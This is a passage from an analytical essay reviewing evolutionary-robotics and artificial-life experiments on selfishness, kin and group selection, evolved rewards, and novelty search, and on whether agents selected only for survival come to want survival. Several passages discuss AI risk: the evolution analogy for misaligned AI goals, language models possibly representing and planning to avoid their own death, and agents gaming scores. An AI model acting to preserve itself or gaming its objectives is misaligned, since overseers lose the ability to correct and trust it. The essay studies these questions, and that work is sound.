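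Another experiment suggested that the swarm was not reaching the best available outcome. The researchers let populations evolve for 1,000 generations at a maximum delay of 400 steps, then abruptly cut it to 200. At first the number of active robots rose sharply while restraint fell. Then both trends reversed, until the populations matched those that had evolved at 200 steps from the start. So the robots were briefly both more selfish and better at surviving, before evolution moved them away from that state.

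Montanier and Bredeche suggest that mEDEA reaches a compromise between survival and stable lines of descent. To support this, they counted the genomes from ten generations earlier that still had descendants, relative to the number of active robots. This ratio fell during the good spell, meaning that a few lineages supplied much of the swarm, and later recovered. They say they do not fully understand why the genomes that were best for survival did not last.

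Part of the answer may be that nothing in the algorithm selects for the number of active robots. A genome spreads if it gets into more lists than the other genomes in its swarm. Each run had only one swarm, so a swarm with more survivors had no other swarms to replace. This explains why evolution need not reach the best state, but not why it moved towards greater restraint. The measure of restraint may also have exaggerated the change. When food suddenly becomes plentiful, batteries fill up and have less room to store energy, so robots count as forgoing less even if they behave as before.

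The experiment counts against the simple argument that survival-only selection makes agents selfish. Robots with no fitness score and no instruction to share evolved to leave some food uneaten, but only where food grew back slowly enough for overeating to do damage.

### Robots that compete for points

In experiments with an explicit score, the behavior that evolves depends heavily on who benefits. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews one in which groups of ten robots pushed tokens to a wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn a point for itself. Large tokens took at least two robots to push, and each one earned a point for all ten members of the group.

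When the arena held only large tokens, robots in all 20 populations evolved to push them together. When it held both large and small tokens, groups of unrelated robots specialised in the small ones. A large token was worth ten times as much to the group, but each pusher gained no more from it than from a small one, and it was harder to move. Groups of clones mostly pushed the large tokens.

A later paper, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, found the same split in simulated pairs of robots that could not remember past encounters. Over 500 generations, robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often, while robots paired with random partners hardly helped at all. When the best robots from the random-partner group could see their partners, they helped even less than they did by accident when their partners were invisible. This may have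 been a side effect of avoiding collisions, which reduce fitness, since a robot that steers clear of its partner will rarely help it.

Competition can also affect what robots reveal. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) put groups of ten unrelated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Robots could also flash a blue light visible to others. The program bred from the top 20% of individuals in the whole population.

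The blue light had no set meaning, and at first the robots flashed it at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more of the flashing happened near the food, and robots evolved to approach the light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight could fit around the food and newcomers sometimes pushed them away. From about generation 16, the light became less informative as robots flashed less, especially near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near the food.

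Some robots kept flashing blue light near food because hiding the food became less useful as more robots did it. Once most robots hid the food, blue light was a poor guide to it, and other robots were less drawn to the light. Flashing near food then put a robot at little disadvantage, so selection against it weakened and mutation kept some flashers in the population. About 11% still flashed more than half the time they were near food.

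The evidence supports concealment, which needs only a network that flashes less when its floor sensor detects food. The press reported this as lying, for example in National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, but "deceive" is a stretch, at least for the average robot. Robots did flash more near poison than near food, but so many gathered at the food that blue light was still a weak sign of food overall, and robots were still slightly attracted to the light after 500 generations. If the light had usually misled them, selection should have made them ignore or avoid it.

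Floreano and Keller report that related robots with the same kind of light readily evolved to signal where food was, even though signaling brought them more competition. Unrelated robots selected as individuals never evolved to do this.

### Selecting groups and selecting individuals

The phrase "selected as individuals" matters because a designer can also keep or discard whole groups. The best-known demonstration used hens, which egg producers house in shared cages where the birds may peck each other to death. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) caged each family of hens with the same father together, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did.

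| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Laying rate (eggs per 100 hen-days) | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, 348 days of survival would have given about 181 eggs, and the rest came from a higher laying rate.

Accounts of Muir's hen experiment usually include a second group of hens. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and after six generations these birds were so vicious that egg production had collapsed. The article's figure of a 160% rise for the group-selected birds matches the rise from 91 to 237 eggs. However, the control line in the 1996 experiment was unselected, and its hens lived one to a cage. Its death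 rate of 9.1% shows that group selection had made crowded cages about as safe as single-bird cages, but a comparison with unselected hens cannot show what selecting individuals does.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, say that individual selection from the same starting population made survival worse. Data on commercial hens also suggest this, but they are weaker evidence about selection because those hens had a different ancestry. Poultry World's *Breeding gentler layers maintain production* reports that, by 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens in shared cages had died, compared with 54% of a control line and 89% of a commercial line. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describe the selected hens as descendants of the control stock and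 the commercial strain as a separate line.

Individual selection can fail in this way because a hen's egg count depends partly on what she does to her neighbours. Breeders can allow for that by scoring each bird as

score = own result + g × (sum of cage-mates' results)

where g = 0 selects individuals and g = 1 selects groups. Take a hen whose aggression gains her 20 eggs a year and costs her cage-mates 60 between them. Her aggression changes her score by 20 − 60g, so it pays at g = 0 and counts against her once g is above one third. Hamilton's rule gives the same sum with r in place of g. If the breeder selects individuals but houses relatives together, aggression stops paying when r is above one third.

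The similarity helps explain why biologists have argued for decades about whether such results show group selection or kin selection. ProSocial World insists on group selection because, by its account, both of Muir's methods used cages of siblings, so kinship cannot explain the difference between them. That is a good argument about the hens, but kinship can still matter. Muir and colleagues bred quail for weight at 43 days, using a standard statistical estimate of each bird's genetic merit, and varied only which birds lived together. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection when cages held families, and by 0.13 grams when they held unrelated birds. Deaths were also lower in the family cages, at 6.6% against 8.5%. Both group and kin selection were at work, because the estimate draws on relatives' results and so automatically gives weight to the group's performance when relatives share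 a cage.

Selection among groups does not always favour kindness. In the 1970s Michael Wade ran the first laboratory experiments on group selection, using flour beetles. In one line he founded new colonies from those with the fewest adults, and colonies became smaller. A colony can be small because its members lay fewer eggs or because they eat one another's eggs, as flour beetles do, and the number of adults does not show which. Muir's hens became gentler because he selected for survival and egg production, which violence reduced.

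### When helping pays

The experimenters arranged the groups in all these experiments except Montanier and Bredeche's. In a survival-only world, relatedness depends on where offspring appear and how far they travel. Thorough mixing brings r close to zero, so help goes to strangers as often as to kin. *A Study of the Coevolution of Digital Organisms* (Falgueras-Cano, Falgueras-Cano and Moya, 2021) found that spreading organisms evenly over a fragmented habitat did not favour eusociality, the close cooperation found in ant colonies. Its model set each species' offspring numbers in advance and normally allowed no mutation, so it shows which types win, not how such behaviour arises.

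Small design choices can affect mixing. In the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, a child appears behind its parent, while attacks hit the squares in front, so a parent cannot kill its newborn without turning round. In mEDEA, a longer radio range carries genomes further and should make neighbours less alike. Shortening the range might therefore produce more restraint than rewriting the controllers, although the kin experiment suggests that the swarm could end up with fewer active robots.

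Unrelated agents can also evolve to cooperate if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. They can then return favours, so helping can benefit the helper if the chance of another meeting is greater than c/b. Kuan and Salecha (2020), in *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, evolved players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They scored 20 players against one another and compared ways of choosing parents and survivors, with 30 runs for each. Cooperation took over when only the top scorers survived, even if the program picked parents at random, but it failed to dominate when the program picked survivors at random, even if only top scorers became parents. The successful players mostly used trigger strategies, which punish a partner that defects.

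Survival-only selection makes agents selfish only under some conditions. It favours taking as much as possible when neighbours are unrelated, meetings are brief, or food returns so quickly that taking more harms nobody. In the last case, calling the agents "selfish" means little, because sharing would gain nothing. Restraint becomes likely when resources recover slowly and its benefits tend to reach agents carrying copies of the same genes. Selection among whole groups can favour restraint further, but it occurs in a survival-only world only if groups live, die and multiply as units.

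### Kin and outsiders

Turchin and Burtsev (2006), in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, let cooperation and aggression evolve together. They gave agents simple senses, a few basic actions and a neural network to connect them, with no score and no ready-made strategies. The Panda's Thumb's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) describes the world as a grid of 30 by 30 cells whose edges joined up. Food appeared in each cell at regular intervals, and any number of agents could share a cell. The first agents moved towards food, ate it when they reached it, and otherwise divided in two. Mutations could then link other senses to other actions. Each agent also carried a marker, a string of ten numbers inherited from its parent.

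When agents could not perceive the markers, three strategies familiar from game theory evolved. Doves fled from others and never attacked. Hawks entered neighbouring cells to attack and rob the agents there. Bourgeois agents stayed at home and attacked intruders, and they took over when a cell had enough food to support a settled agent.

When agents could perceive the markers, they evolved to treat similar and dissimilar agents differently. Cooperative doves ignored strangers but left a cell if it held others like themselves, which spared their kin the competition. "Ravens" also made way for their kin but attacked strangers. "Starlings" lived in groups and mobbed intruders, though only where a cell had enough food for several agents. Ravens could still evolve where food was scarcer.

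A raven that gives up a feeding place to a relative may well be an altruist by the evolutionary definition, even though it kills or robs everyone else. Hamilton's rule allows for both behaviors because it weights effects on a recipient by relatedness, r. When r = 0, harming a stranger can spread as a behavior if it benefits the attacker. Evidence that evolved agents make sacrifices for one another is therefore no reason to expect them to spare anyone outside their lineage.

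## Do agents selected for survival come to want survival?

Selection can make a population very good at surviving without giving any of its members the aim of staying alive. Hunger spread among animals because it made them eat, and those that ate lived long enough to breed. Philosophers of biology call this the selected effect of hunger, meaning the benefit to past animals that explains why present ones have it. A hungry animal wants food, even when the food is poisoned or the animal is too old to breed. In the same way, fear makes an animal run from a shadow and curiosity makes it look behind a rock, and both can keep it alive although it has no idea of survival.

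The robots and programs described so far had little room for goals, so agents that learn are more informative. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its controller so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. A designer usually writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, but it can also be part of the genome, so that it mutates and passes to offspring. Researchers can then inspect the evolved function for evidence of what the agents learn to seek. A reward function is closer to a value than a count of kills or copies is, although it isn't a feeling, and an agent may learn something other than what its rewards favour.

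Evolved rewards are probably for things other than survival, because an agent dies only once and cannot learn from it. In Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, the computer scientist David Ackley says that he looked for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" and settled on death. To learn within its lifetime, an agent needs frequent signals that arrive before the damage is done, such as the taste of food or the sight of a predator.

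Some of the signals that guide an agent's learning have to be inborn. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that an agent needs a way to evaluate results in order to learn. It can learn a new way only by using one it already has, so it cannot have learned the first.

### Inherited evaluations

In 1991, Ackley and his colleague Michael Littman built a world where such evaluations could evolve. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* describes it as a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Agents died if they ran out of energy or a predator caught them, and reproduced once they had stored enough energy. The program computed no fitness score.

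Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network took in what the agent could sense and chose one of four directions to move. The evaluation network took in the same information and produced a single number for how good the situation was. Its weights never changed during life. The action network's weights started at inherited values and changed at every step according to

reinforcement = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

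If the evaluation rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after a step towards a plant, the agent became more likely to repeat that move in similar situations. An agent born with an evaluation that rated predators highly would learn just as readily to approach them. Nothing would correct that evaluation during its life, but it would probably leave few offspring to inherit it. Offspring received the weights their parents were born with and nothing their parents had learned.

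Ackley and Littman ran 100 populations of each of several types until each died out or reached a million steps. Evolution without learning did little better than fixed random networks, and both did considerably worse than agents that moved at random. Learning without evolution did almost as well as the two combined. The researchers suggested that a good evaluation function is easier to find than a good action function.

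By a rough calculation, random founders are much more likely to value food than to approach it. An evaluation network needs four weights with the right sign to value food in all four directions, which random weights provide about one time in 16. The action network has two outputs, so it needs eight weights with the right sign to approach food from all four directions, which happens about one time in 256. Founders that value food can then learn to approach it.

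Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world because the original report left out learning rates, code and statistical tests. They ran each type 4,000 times, stopping at 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Average steps survived by the population |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
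| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Populations lasted about 60 steps longer when evolution was added to learning, but almost 70 steps less when it was added to fixed networks. The poor result for evolution alone in the original runs was therefore not due to chance. But 2,000 steps is a short time for evolution, so the comparison mostly shows which populations survive a difficult start.

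In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's learning rule, an agent learns from changes in its inherited evaluation, not from survival time. This contradicts their claim that each agent "internally optimizes for maximum expected survival". The researchers measured survival, but an agent with a bad evaluation network would learn behavior that shortens its life.

The agents in the original world may have come closer to valuing survival than most. Batali and Grundy note that the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. An agent that valued high levels of both would value something very close to staying alive. Even so, it would be responding only to those inputs, and falsely high readings would satisfy it just as well.

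Ackley and Littman also found that evaluations can decay. They extended one long-lived run and measured how quickly different genes changed. Mutation affected all genes equally, so a gene that stayed the same was probably one that agents needed. For the first 600,000 steps, the genes for evaluating food changed most slowly. After that, the genes for acting on food changed most slowly. Mitchell explains this with the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps a lineage alive long enough for the learned behaviour to become inborn. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, so they needed to value it. Once they were born approaching it, the valuation mattered less and mutations could degrade it.

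This comes from a single run, but it suggests that selection for survival can remove a want as well as create one. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes a more general version of the idea, in which agents first discover what is worth learning by learning from rewards. Mutations then let other information influence the learning process, and selection keeps the mutations that help, so the species relies less and less on explicit rewards.

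### Why the best reward is not fitness

It may seem that evolution would do best to reward agents for fitness itself and that anything else is a crude substitute. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated this as a problem to solve by computer. For a given fitness function F, the optimal reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness on average:

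R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from reward R in its environment. R and F are separate quantities in this formula, and nothing requires the best R to equal F. Singh and colleagues found that many other reward functions did better than the obvious one, even in simple problems.

This is because agents have limited time and ability to learn. Suppose an agent lives for 1,000 steps and, as a beginner, finds food by chance once every 800 steps. If only eating is rewarded, it gets about one reward to learn from. If smelling food is also rewarded, and happens every 20 steps, it gets about 50 more. An agent with both rewards will probably eat more, although the smell it has also learned to seek has no nutritional value.

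Evolved evaluations can be inaccurate in useful ways. Batali and Grundy used an explicit fitness function to evolve learning agents in abstract worlds with sixteen states and four actions. The agents' evolved evaluations were often fairly accurate, but they tended to distort the world systematically, often in ways that improved behaviour. For example, if only some red berries were poisonous, an agent that disliked all red berries would misjudge the harmless ones, but it wouldn't have to learn the difference by eating them.

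### Evolved tastes for food, effort and predators

Singh and colleagues judged rewards by a fitness function they had written. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let rewards evolve through births and deaths alone. Their agents became less likely to die and more likely to reproduce as their energy rose. Each inherited two numbers, one for how rewarding it found food and the other for how rewarding it found effort:

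reward = w(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × w(effort) × effort

From random starting values, the food weight became positive, as expected. The effort weight became slightly negative in some cases, rather like fatigue, and strongly positive in others. The positive values surprised the researchers, because effort uses energy and agents rewarded for it can become too active to forage efficiently. They later suggested that constant movement may help with exploration. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving. When the researchers added poor or poisonous food, the rewards for it were unstable, while the reward for normal food remained stable.

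Kanagawa and Doya later added predators in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025). Prey inherited two more reward weights, one for seeing predators and one for seeing other prey. A negative weight for predators works like fear. Newborns inherited only their reward weights and started with random networks, so they had to learn all their behaviour from scratch.

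Fear evolved in many of the prey, but in two of the five main runs most prey came to find the sight of a predator rewarding. In both of those runs, prey also evolved a strong liking for one another. The researchers think living in groups may have protected them well enough to make individual avoidance unnecessary. A third run supports this explanation. Its prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lived in larger groups and mostly found the sight of predators rewarding, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The more solitary lineage began to outnumber the other between 8 and 9 million steps.

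So populations facing the same danger evolved opposite attitudes to it. Someone who knew only that predators were killing the prey could not have predicted what the prey would learn to seek.

The prey's fears were also specific, and selection did not give the agents a general aversion to things that endangered them. In a world with pitfalls instead of predators, agents did not evolve a fear of pitfalls, even though an agent that hit one lost 10 units of energy, as much as it would get from ten items of food. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear, and they did find stronger fear where predators had larger mouths.

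Survival-only selection could hardly have made the agents in these experiments want survival, because the researchers had decided in advance what the agents could find rewarding and had not included survival. The agents could sense their own energy, but their reward did not depend on it. The experiments show that survival-only selection produces other wants, but they leave open whether it would have produced a want for survival if the reward function had included a term for it.

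### Rewards that keep changing

A fixed preference can become harmful when the environment changes. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures called Ents that could eat plants and one another, process inedible fruit into cakes, and give each other things such as coins. Each Ent inherited from its mother a reward coefficient for each component of its reward function and an expectation of how much reward that component would bring. It updated both from its own experience and passed the updated versions to its offspring.

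The population of Ents gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run. It also strengthened helpful behaviours and responded sensibly to new items. Bailey stresses that nothing explicitly encouraged them to survive.

Selection doesn't fully explain these results, though. Parents passed on changes they had acquired during their lives, which animals cannot do genetically, and the designer wrote the rule for making those changes. The results show that values can keep up with a changing world when there is a mechanism for revising them. In most of the experiments in this section, that mechanism was mutation and death, which work slowly.

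### A reward equal to fitness

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) wrote a reward function instead of evolving one. When several agents evolve together, each one's success depends on what the others do, so the best reward function keeps changing and evolution has to keep adapting to it. They avoided this problem by using a reward that counts copies of the agent's genes.

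The kinship between two agents is the share of their genes that match. At each step, a living agent's reward is the sum of its kinship with every living agent, itself included. When it dies, its final reward is the sum of its kinship with every agent alive at each later step, with later steps counting for less.

An agent with four living clones therefore gets 5 points per step. If it dies and the clones live on, they still add 4 points per step to its final reward. Suppose it could live another 10 steps, but its death would give a clone enough food to raise a child that lives for 50. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the agent would lose 10 points by dying and gain 50 from the child.

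This reward resembles Hamilton's rule, except that k counts every genetic match, not just those beyond what chance would produce. If all agents in a population shared half their genes by chance, the reward would count unrelated agents as half related. The problem didn't arise in the researchers' simpler world, where each of the five founders had a different single gene and children were exact copies of their parents.

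Agents in that world first learned to survive, and found that attacking others was always advantageous. Then they became good enough at gathering food to reproduce, so they met more relatives, and killings within families peaked. In a third phase they learned to recognise kin. Violence within families fell and lifespans reached their maximum. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them. Populations grew and average lifespans fell.

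These agents had a reward that closely matched evolutionary fitness, and it led them to give up their lives. An agent that wants fitness wants to survive only as long as its survival helps its genes. Ackley found a related conflict when he edited the genes of his evolved creatures by hand. Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that the edited individuals did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted they would last 300 generations.

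The cannibalism is not evidence about what survival-only selection produces, because the agents' reward did not evolve. Abrantes and colleagues say the reward is "given by God" and is possible only in a simulation. The agents could also sense kinship and family size directly, whereas an evolved animal has to infer kinship from cues such as smell or who shared its nest.

### Is "drive" the right word?

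*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an experiment that removed the reward. It placed simulated bodies in a virtual Petri dish with a moving food source. Each body was steered by a tiny controller until the controller's internal clock ran out, and the clock ran twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the same body. No controller could sense its own clock.

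This is selection by survival in the narrow sense, since lineages gain only by lasting longer, so it should be an especially good place to look for a desire to last. Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages and three independent runs. Shkolnikov measured the share of time bodies spent in the region around the food.

In the first world, a built-in guidance signal already brought the body close to the food. Selection added an almost constant backward push. This kept the body moving too slowly for its heading to update, so it settled just inside the food region. A push that used no sensors did equally well.

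In the second world, the guidance signal was out of date. A controller with twenty parameters evolved to steer by a local food signal, and the share of time near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. The share was 40.5% with the best constant push and 67.4% with a steering controller that Shkolnikov wrote by hand.

In the third world, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor halfway through the run. Populations that could no longer mutate steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that could still mutate recovered in all three runs to above the level of the best constant push. In another test, where the food moved to a different source, populations that could still mutate spent 54% to 80% of their time near it, compared with 17% to 43% for those that could not.

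Shkolnikov calls what evolved a drive, defined as the influence that decides whether current behaviour should "continue, stop or change". The word fits the individual controllers poorly. The backward push in the first world was the same whatever happened, so it did not decide anything. Hunger, the standard example of a drive, grows with need and fades once the animal has eaten. The steering controllers responded to the food signal, but they had no information about how long they had left, so their response could not grow stronger when they were about to expire.

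The last two tests are similar to the one suggested earlier for the grid-world miners, in which the sea is moved to the other side of the beach. An animal with reversed vision would also go the wrong way at first, even if it badly wanted food, but if it kept trying, it might notice the mistake and correct it. The frozen controllers could not do this. The mistake was corrected only when controllers with unsuitable weights died and mutants replaced them.

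Shkolnikov accepts much of this, saying that the results do not establish self-preservation by an individual controller and attributing agency to the whole process of a lasting body and a changing population of controllers. That process does adapt to keep bodies near food, but biologists already call this selection. "Steering rule" would be a better name for what an individual controller has. The paper's larger proposal, to give AI agents a lasting drive of this kind, remains untested.

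### Have humans escaped evolution's aim?

The same questions come up about humans, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI also disagree about the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argue that natural selection shaped humans entirely by how well they passed on their genes, yet humans want other things. People like sugar, sex and the respect of their friends. For most of human history, pursuing these things tended to lead to surviving children. When contraception let people have sex without reproducing, they readily adopted it. Few men are eager to donate sperm, though it could pass on their genes with little effort. Since such strong selection for passing on genes didn't make humans want to do so, they argue, developers who reward an AI for good results should not expect it to want what the developers want.

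One reply is that evolution succeeded with humans, since a designer who wanted an ape that spread its genes would be very pleased with the result. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell points out that there are more than 8 billion people, while all the other great apes together number fewer than a million. Most people also still want children and put great effort into raising them.

However, population size is a poor measure of this. If humans increased from 10,000 to 8 billion over 4,000 generations, the population grew by an average of only 0.34% per generation, or about 2.007 surviving children per woman. A species whose members cared only about food and sex could grow that much if it discovered farming. Fitness is also relative. A gene spreads by leaving more copies than its alternatives, and doubling the whole population doesn't by itself increase the gene's share.

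Cannell's side can answer that motives don't matter if the results are good, and that a developer would be content with an AI that did the right things for slightly wrong reasons. This is the optimistic view's strongest point, but it depends on the results staying good. They already look worse in many countries when measured by reproduction. Where women have an average of 1.4 children, against the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population, each generation is a third smaller than the last. Selection may eventually correct this if a stronger wish for children is partly heritable and spreads, but that would take many generations, whereas the fall in birth rates took two or three.

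Another reply is that evolution had no aim. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety, argues that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and was never a target. A taste for sugar spread where sweet things were usually ripe fruit. Nothing in that process specified that the taste should keep serving reproduction once there were sweet shops, so humans haven't failed at a task by eating sweets. This describes natural selection correctly, and it fits the simulated worlds with no fitness function.

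The objection that evolution has no intentions weakens the pessimistic argument less than it might seem to, because the argument doesn't need evolution to have any. A developer does have intentions, and has a problem if selecting for a result produces agents that pursue something else.

A better objection is that nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until modern times, so selection could not favour people who aimed at it. It could act only on tastes and feelings that brains could already have. Developers, by contrast, can choose what an AI learns from, examine it during training and describe the intended goal in words. The agents of Abrantes and colleagues fit this objection, since they learned to act for their genes once they had a reward that counted genes and a sense that detected kin. The pessimists can reply that genes in a simulation are easy to count, and that nobody knows how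 to write an equally exact reward for what people want from an AI.

The human case is therefore good evidence that strong selection for a result can produce agents that don't want it. It is much weaker evidence about how often this will happen when someone chooses the training and checks the results, because no one did either during human evolution.

Survival differs from fitness here because people have long understood death, and most want to avoid it. They take bitter medicine and wear seat belts, which no inherited taste or fear would make them do. Selection may have directly favoured wanting to survive, but part of the desire comes from reasoning, since a person who wants to see a grandchild grow up has to be alive to do so. An agent can reason this way only if it can represent its own death and plan to avoid it. A controller with twenty parameters is far too simple to do this, but language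 models that have learned from human writing may be able to.

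## Why leave out every goal but survival?

People build survival-only worlds mostly because they want evolution to be inventive, and they argue that a fixed goal limits what can evolve. Their arguments don't imply that agents evolved without a goal will treat one another better, and Ray found Tierra's parasites and cheaters encouraging.

### Organisms that create each other's problems

Ray argued that if a simulator does the copying, its programmer must also decide beforehand what qualifies an organism to be copied. Organisms that copy themselves can "invent their own fitness functions", because the success of each depends on what the others do.

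His example is algae in the ancient sea. Before anything ate them, their success depended on how efficiently they turned sunlight and nutrients into new cells. Then one variant began to engulf others, and success also depended on catching cells or not being caught. Nobody had to add these tests, and every new way of catching or escaping would create more. Tierra's first program only had to copy itself quickly, but once parasites appeared, its descendants also benefited from resisting them.

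A fixed score f(a) depends only on the agent a, while implicit fitness w(a, P) also depends on the population P around it. For example, a Tierra parasite can copy itself only when hosts are nearby, even though its code is the same without them.

Ray's argument is weakened by the fact that a designer can also write a score that depends on rivals. The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims did this in 1994, when he evolved simulated creatures that fought in pairs for possession of a cube. Taylor ranks the resulting arms races among the most impressive results in virtual evolution up to 2014. Every run of Tierra, by contrast, eventually reached a state where new variants no longer made any difference to fitness. Ray's case against fixed scores is good, but organisms can create problems for each other with or without a score, and removing the score doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing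 so.

### Getting only what you ask for

In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, Channon and Damper make the stricter argument that artificial selection can select only for what somebody has specified. If anything else emerges, it must come from the only other kind of selection, which arises from the workings of the system itself and which they call natural selection. On their view, a fitness function is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour that goes beyond the designer's plans.

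They also make the practical complaint that good scores are very hard to write. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried in 1996 to evolve simulated fish that swim in schools, and failed. They concluded that writing a score that captures schooling could be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand. Pichler and Cañamero explain part of the difficulty in *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour*. A score has to identify the finished behaviour, but it also has to guide evolution at the start, when no agent does anything like it. If every random fish scores zero for schooling, the program has no basis for selecting one over another.

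The practical complaint is stronger than the argument from logic. A score specifies a result but not the means of reaching it. A designer who rewards distance walked has not specified a gait, yet gaits evolve, even when each robot has no other organisms to interact with. Some of these unspecified means are ways of gaming the score. Channon and Damper say that their conclusion holds "by our definitions", and it depends heavily on them. If every cause of selection outside the designer's specification counts as natural selection, then the conclusion that unspecified behaviour needs natural selection follows largely from the definition. It is still true, more narrowly, that a fixed score poses no new problems once the population has met it.

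### When a score leads the wrong way

A designer who knows what she wants may still fail to get it if she scores agents on how close they come. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you first have to push them further in, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time.

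Their main test was a maze. A simulated robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and its score was

f = b − d

where d is its straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the trial and b is a constant that keeps scores positive. Suppose b is 300. A robot stuck in a dead end 40 units from the goal scores 260. Another robot has started down the only corridor that leads to the goal, but the corridor begins by heading away from it, so the robot finishes 150 units off and scores 150. The program breeds from the first robot, and the population fills the dead end.

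Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, has no term for the goal. After each trial the program compares where the robot finished with where other robots finished, both those in the current population and those in an archive of past robots that were unusual in their time. The novelty of robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 3 and 4 gets a novelty score of 3. One whose nearest neighbours are at 20, 25 and 30 gets 25, so the program is more likely to copy it. Robots that score above a set threshold also enter the archive. Once a few robots have reached a dead end, finishing there is no longer new, and the population spreads to other parts of the maze. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

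The researchers used the same evolutionary method each time and changed only the rule for scoring. As a check, they also gave robots random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

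On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while scoring robots by closeness to the goal needed 56,334. On the hard maze, scoring by closeness was no better than scoring at random. Novelty search had a smaller advantage with a two-legged walking robot. It produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when walkers were scored by distance.

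Novelty search stops working in the maze with missing walls because a robot can leave the maze and finish somewhere new every time, without learning anything about corridors. In the closed maze, the walls limit the number of new places, so the search eventually reaches the goal. The definition of "new" also matters. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could count as the same, and only 11 of 40 runs on the hard maze succeeded.

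They warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, because it has no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one. They suggest using an ordinary fitness score to refine what it finds.

Novelty search also selects by an outside criterion rather than by survival alone. A program outside the robots' world still scores each robot and breeds from the highest scorers. A walking robot that falls over in an unprecedented way scores well, although it would soon die in a world where it had to find food. Lehman and Stanley's results are strong evidence that rewarding the final goal can be a poor way to reach it, but they did not test whether a population selected only for survival would have got through the maze.

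There is reason to doubt this, because selection for survival can be deceptive in the same way. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists who think that strong selection for survival and reproduction often prevents complexity from evolving, since some intermediate forms are less fit than their predecessors. This probably applies to the mining trips in Bejjani and colleagues' grid world, where survival-only selection penalises walking inland until agents can also find their way back.

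Lehman and Stanley argue that nature requires only that an organism reproduce. There are many ways to do this, and a new way of living can spare an organism from competition. They think natural evolution is partly a passive search for novelty among organisms that meet this minimum. That seems right where space and food are plentiful. But in a crowded world such as Tierra's, reproducing is not enough if a neighbour does it faster, and an unpromising intermediate form may not last long.

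### One hard task or thirty-two linked ones

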